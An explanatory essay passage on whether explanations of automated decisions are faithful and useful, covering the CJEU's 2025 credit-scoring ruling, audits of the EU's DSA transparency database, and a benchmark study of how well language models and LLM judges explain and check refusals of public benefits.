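The court asked an expert what the company should have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. If people with nearly the same data had received very different scores, the company must have left something out.

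### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. As in Regulation B, the word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. A company can't meet this requirement by describing how its system is supposed to work, or by reporting a score that did not lead to the decision.

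The judges based this result on the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR allows people to contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, and they can't do this effectively without knowing the reasons. The explanation therefore also has to be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula is not enough, even if it is the most faithful explanation possible, because it won't help a customer who can't read it. A detailed description of every step is not enough either.

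These two demands conflict, because an explanation short enough for most people will leave out much of what a complicated model does.

As a partial solution, the court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, according to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company might write, "If you had lived at your address for two more years, we would have approved the contract." Such a statement can be short and exactly true however complicated the model is. Anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the address history and running the model again. The statement also gives the direction and size of the effect, which American lenders can leave out.

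The reason given would not have to be something the customer can change. CK could do nothing about her age, but if a different date of birth would have reversed the decision, she would have good grounds to contest the refusal. A company could still mislead people by choosing the least embarrassing of several true sentences, such as the one about the address.

A company that claims part of its method is a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't keep a rule that generally denies people access whenever a trade secret is involved.

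*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how heavily an agency weighs each piece of data.

The 2025 commentary still welcomes the ruling as a first step, because an authority can now see what agencies had refused to show anyone. This access may be more useful than what the customer sees for checking whether an explanation is faithful. An authority with the formula and the data can recalculate the score, while CK could only notice that the refusal did not fit the good score.

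### Statements of reasons from online platforms

When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to send the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The platform must give the facts it relied on, disclose whether it used automated tools and tell the user how to appeal. It must also identify the law or platform rule at issue and explain why the user's content breaks it.

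As written, this covers both faithfulness and correctness. The facts that the platform says it relied on should be the ones behind its decision, and its account of the violation should be right about the post. A platform could meet one requirement without the other. For example, a filter might remove a post just for naming a drug, while the platform's statement correctly says that the user was selling it.

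Platforms also have to send their statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry is a form with mandatory and optional fields, such as the type of content, the kind of violation and whether a program detected the post or made the decision. The database does not contain the posts, so outsiders can check whether the reasons are specific and consistent with each other, but not whether they are correct.

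*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.58 billion statements that eight social media platforms submitted between March and October 2024, though the totals it gives for each platform add up to only 1.33 billion. TikTok submitted 646 million statements, about a thousand times as many as X, which submitted 628,000.

The researchers wanted to know whether platforms had moderated differently around the European Parliament elections that June. They found no general change, so they examined five sudden spikes in moderation. In most cases, they couldn't tell whether the spike was related to the elections, because platforms often filled the mandatory fields with generic values and left the optional ones empty. On May 10, for instance, TikTok suspended many accounts for being outside the scope of its service and breaking its guidelines. On July 21,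 YouTube removed many advertisements for "other restricted businesses" without saying which businesses.

In September, LinkedIn acted against a surge of comments and marked them as harmful to civic discourse or elections. The moderation delays showed that users had posted the comments about 45 days earlier, in mid-July. That specific reason, together with the posting dates, was enough for Shahi and colleagues to link the surge to the elections with confidence.

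Some entries are hard to believe. X reported no delay between posting and moderation in any of its statements. That would mean it never acted on a post from an earlier day, even though people can report old posts at any time. The database can't show whether X works this way or fills in the dates carelessly.

Shahi and colleagues report that earlier audits found similar problems. One used a 10-day sample from all platforms and found inconsistencies and breaches of the rules. Another covered 100 days and concluded that platforms met the formal requirements but often left out optional details. It also found significant differences between the database and the platforms' own transparency reports. The later study suggests that little had improved by the end of 2024.

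These audits test the database, and the messages users receive may contain more detail. But if regulators rely on the database to oversee platforms, they can learn from most entries only that the platform chose a category.

Other researchers have used LLMs to link the statements to the relevant sections of platforms' terms of service. This may help users understand a vague statement, but it can't show which section the platform applied. The model supplies a reason that fits a decision already made, much as the SEC's lawyers did in *Chenery*.

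### When a true reason is bad advice

An explanation can be correct and faithful and still fail to help the person who receives it. Suppose a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave this case, the rules and the decision to Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google. The model explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets below $100,000 and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

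Someone who relies on an AI monitor can have the same problem. If an agent breaks two rules and the monitor correctly names only one, an engineer who fixes that violation will leave the other in place.

Arunkumar V worked out that an explanation can help exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason for the refusal. A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. The housing case has two reasons, the assets and the home. Each is a single fact, so an explanation must cite both to help.

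If an explanation mentions none of the facts in one of the reasons for a refusal, the applicant can change everything it mentions and still be refused, because that reason's facts guarantee a refusal. If it includes at least one fact from every reason, the facts it leaves out can't guarantee a refusal, so some change to the cited facts will succeed. Naming one reason is therefore enough only when it shares at least one fact with each of the others. The test also keeps the request itself fixed, since a student who wants one kind of grant gains little from advice to apply for another.

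The benchmark has seven sets of rules. Four control access to computer systems, and three are simplified versions of the American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough. Refusals with several reasons were common under the benefit rules. Under the food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that led to refusal had more than one reason, as did 3,246 of 3,428 under the student aid rules. These figures count each combination once, so they don't show how many real applicants face the problem.

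Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program applied the test. When a refusal had several reasons, the leading commercial models passed 92–99% of the time, and the smallest open models passed 23–70%. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But even the commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more reasons.

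### Asking judges the right question

A company could try to catch bad explanations by having an LLM judge review them. Arunkumar V tested three judges, each on 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several reasons. The judges scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would lead to approval, and how good it was overall.

The AUCs in the table show how well each rating separated explanations that passed the test from those that failed.

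| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUC, "Would acting on it work?" | AUC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The ratings for true reasons barely helped to identify explanations that would leave someone with another refusal. The theory partly predicts this, because a true reason can be one of several. A program that checked whether the explanation named a rule that had caused the refusal also did no better than chance (0.49 across all the models).

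But the judges were also poor at the question they had to answer. Their ratings barely distinguished explanations that named such a rule from those that did not (AUCs of 0.54 to 0.56). They approved almost everything, so a company could not rely on them to check for correct reasons.

Two of the judges did very well when asked whether the advice would work. On a sample of 700 explanations, GPT-6 Luna did just as well when this was the only question it answered. When it rated only overall quality, its ratings were less useful (0.89 instead of 0.94), so thinking about the outcome first had probably helped.

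Qwen3.8-27B remained unreliable, even though it had been the hardest judge to mislead in the earlier test of values that agents pass to their tools. Success at one kind of checking is therefore weak evidence of success at another. Without an exact test like this one, a company would not know whether its judge was reliable.

### Writing better explanations

Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference in the three small models that Arunkumar V tried. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, but it also made explanations longer, and most of the small models cited more irrelevant facts. The three small models did best, passing 95% of the time on average, when the program that made the decision calculated the reasons and the models only wrote them up.

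However, complete explanations can be long. In refusals with four or more reasons, a useful explanation had to cover changes to 4.5 facts on average. Yet according to the American commentary on credit notices, more than four reasons are unlikely to help anyone. That advice makes more sense for a points system, where a large improvement in one factor can make up for weakness in another. When any one rule can lead to refusal, an applicant who fixes every problem on a short list can still be refused for one left off it. In computer security, though, a complete list may help an intruder learn how the defences work.

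The test is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if the explanation doesn't say which one. When the three small models gave people exact instructions for what to change and a program carried them out, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval, although 25% to 34% had passed the test.

Among refusals with several reasons, facts that the applicant couldn't reasonably change were enough for a refusal in 45% of food assistance cases and 86% of housing cases. These applicants need to be told that reapplying won't help, but Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models' output would include this.
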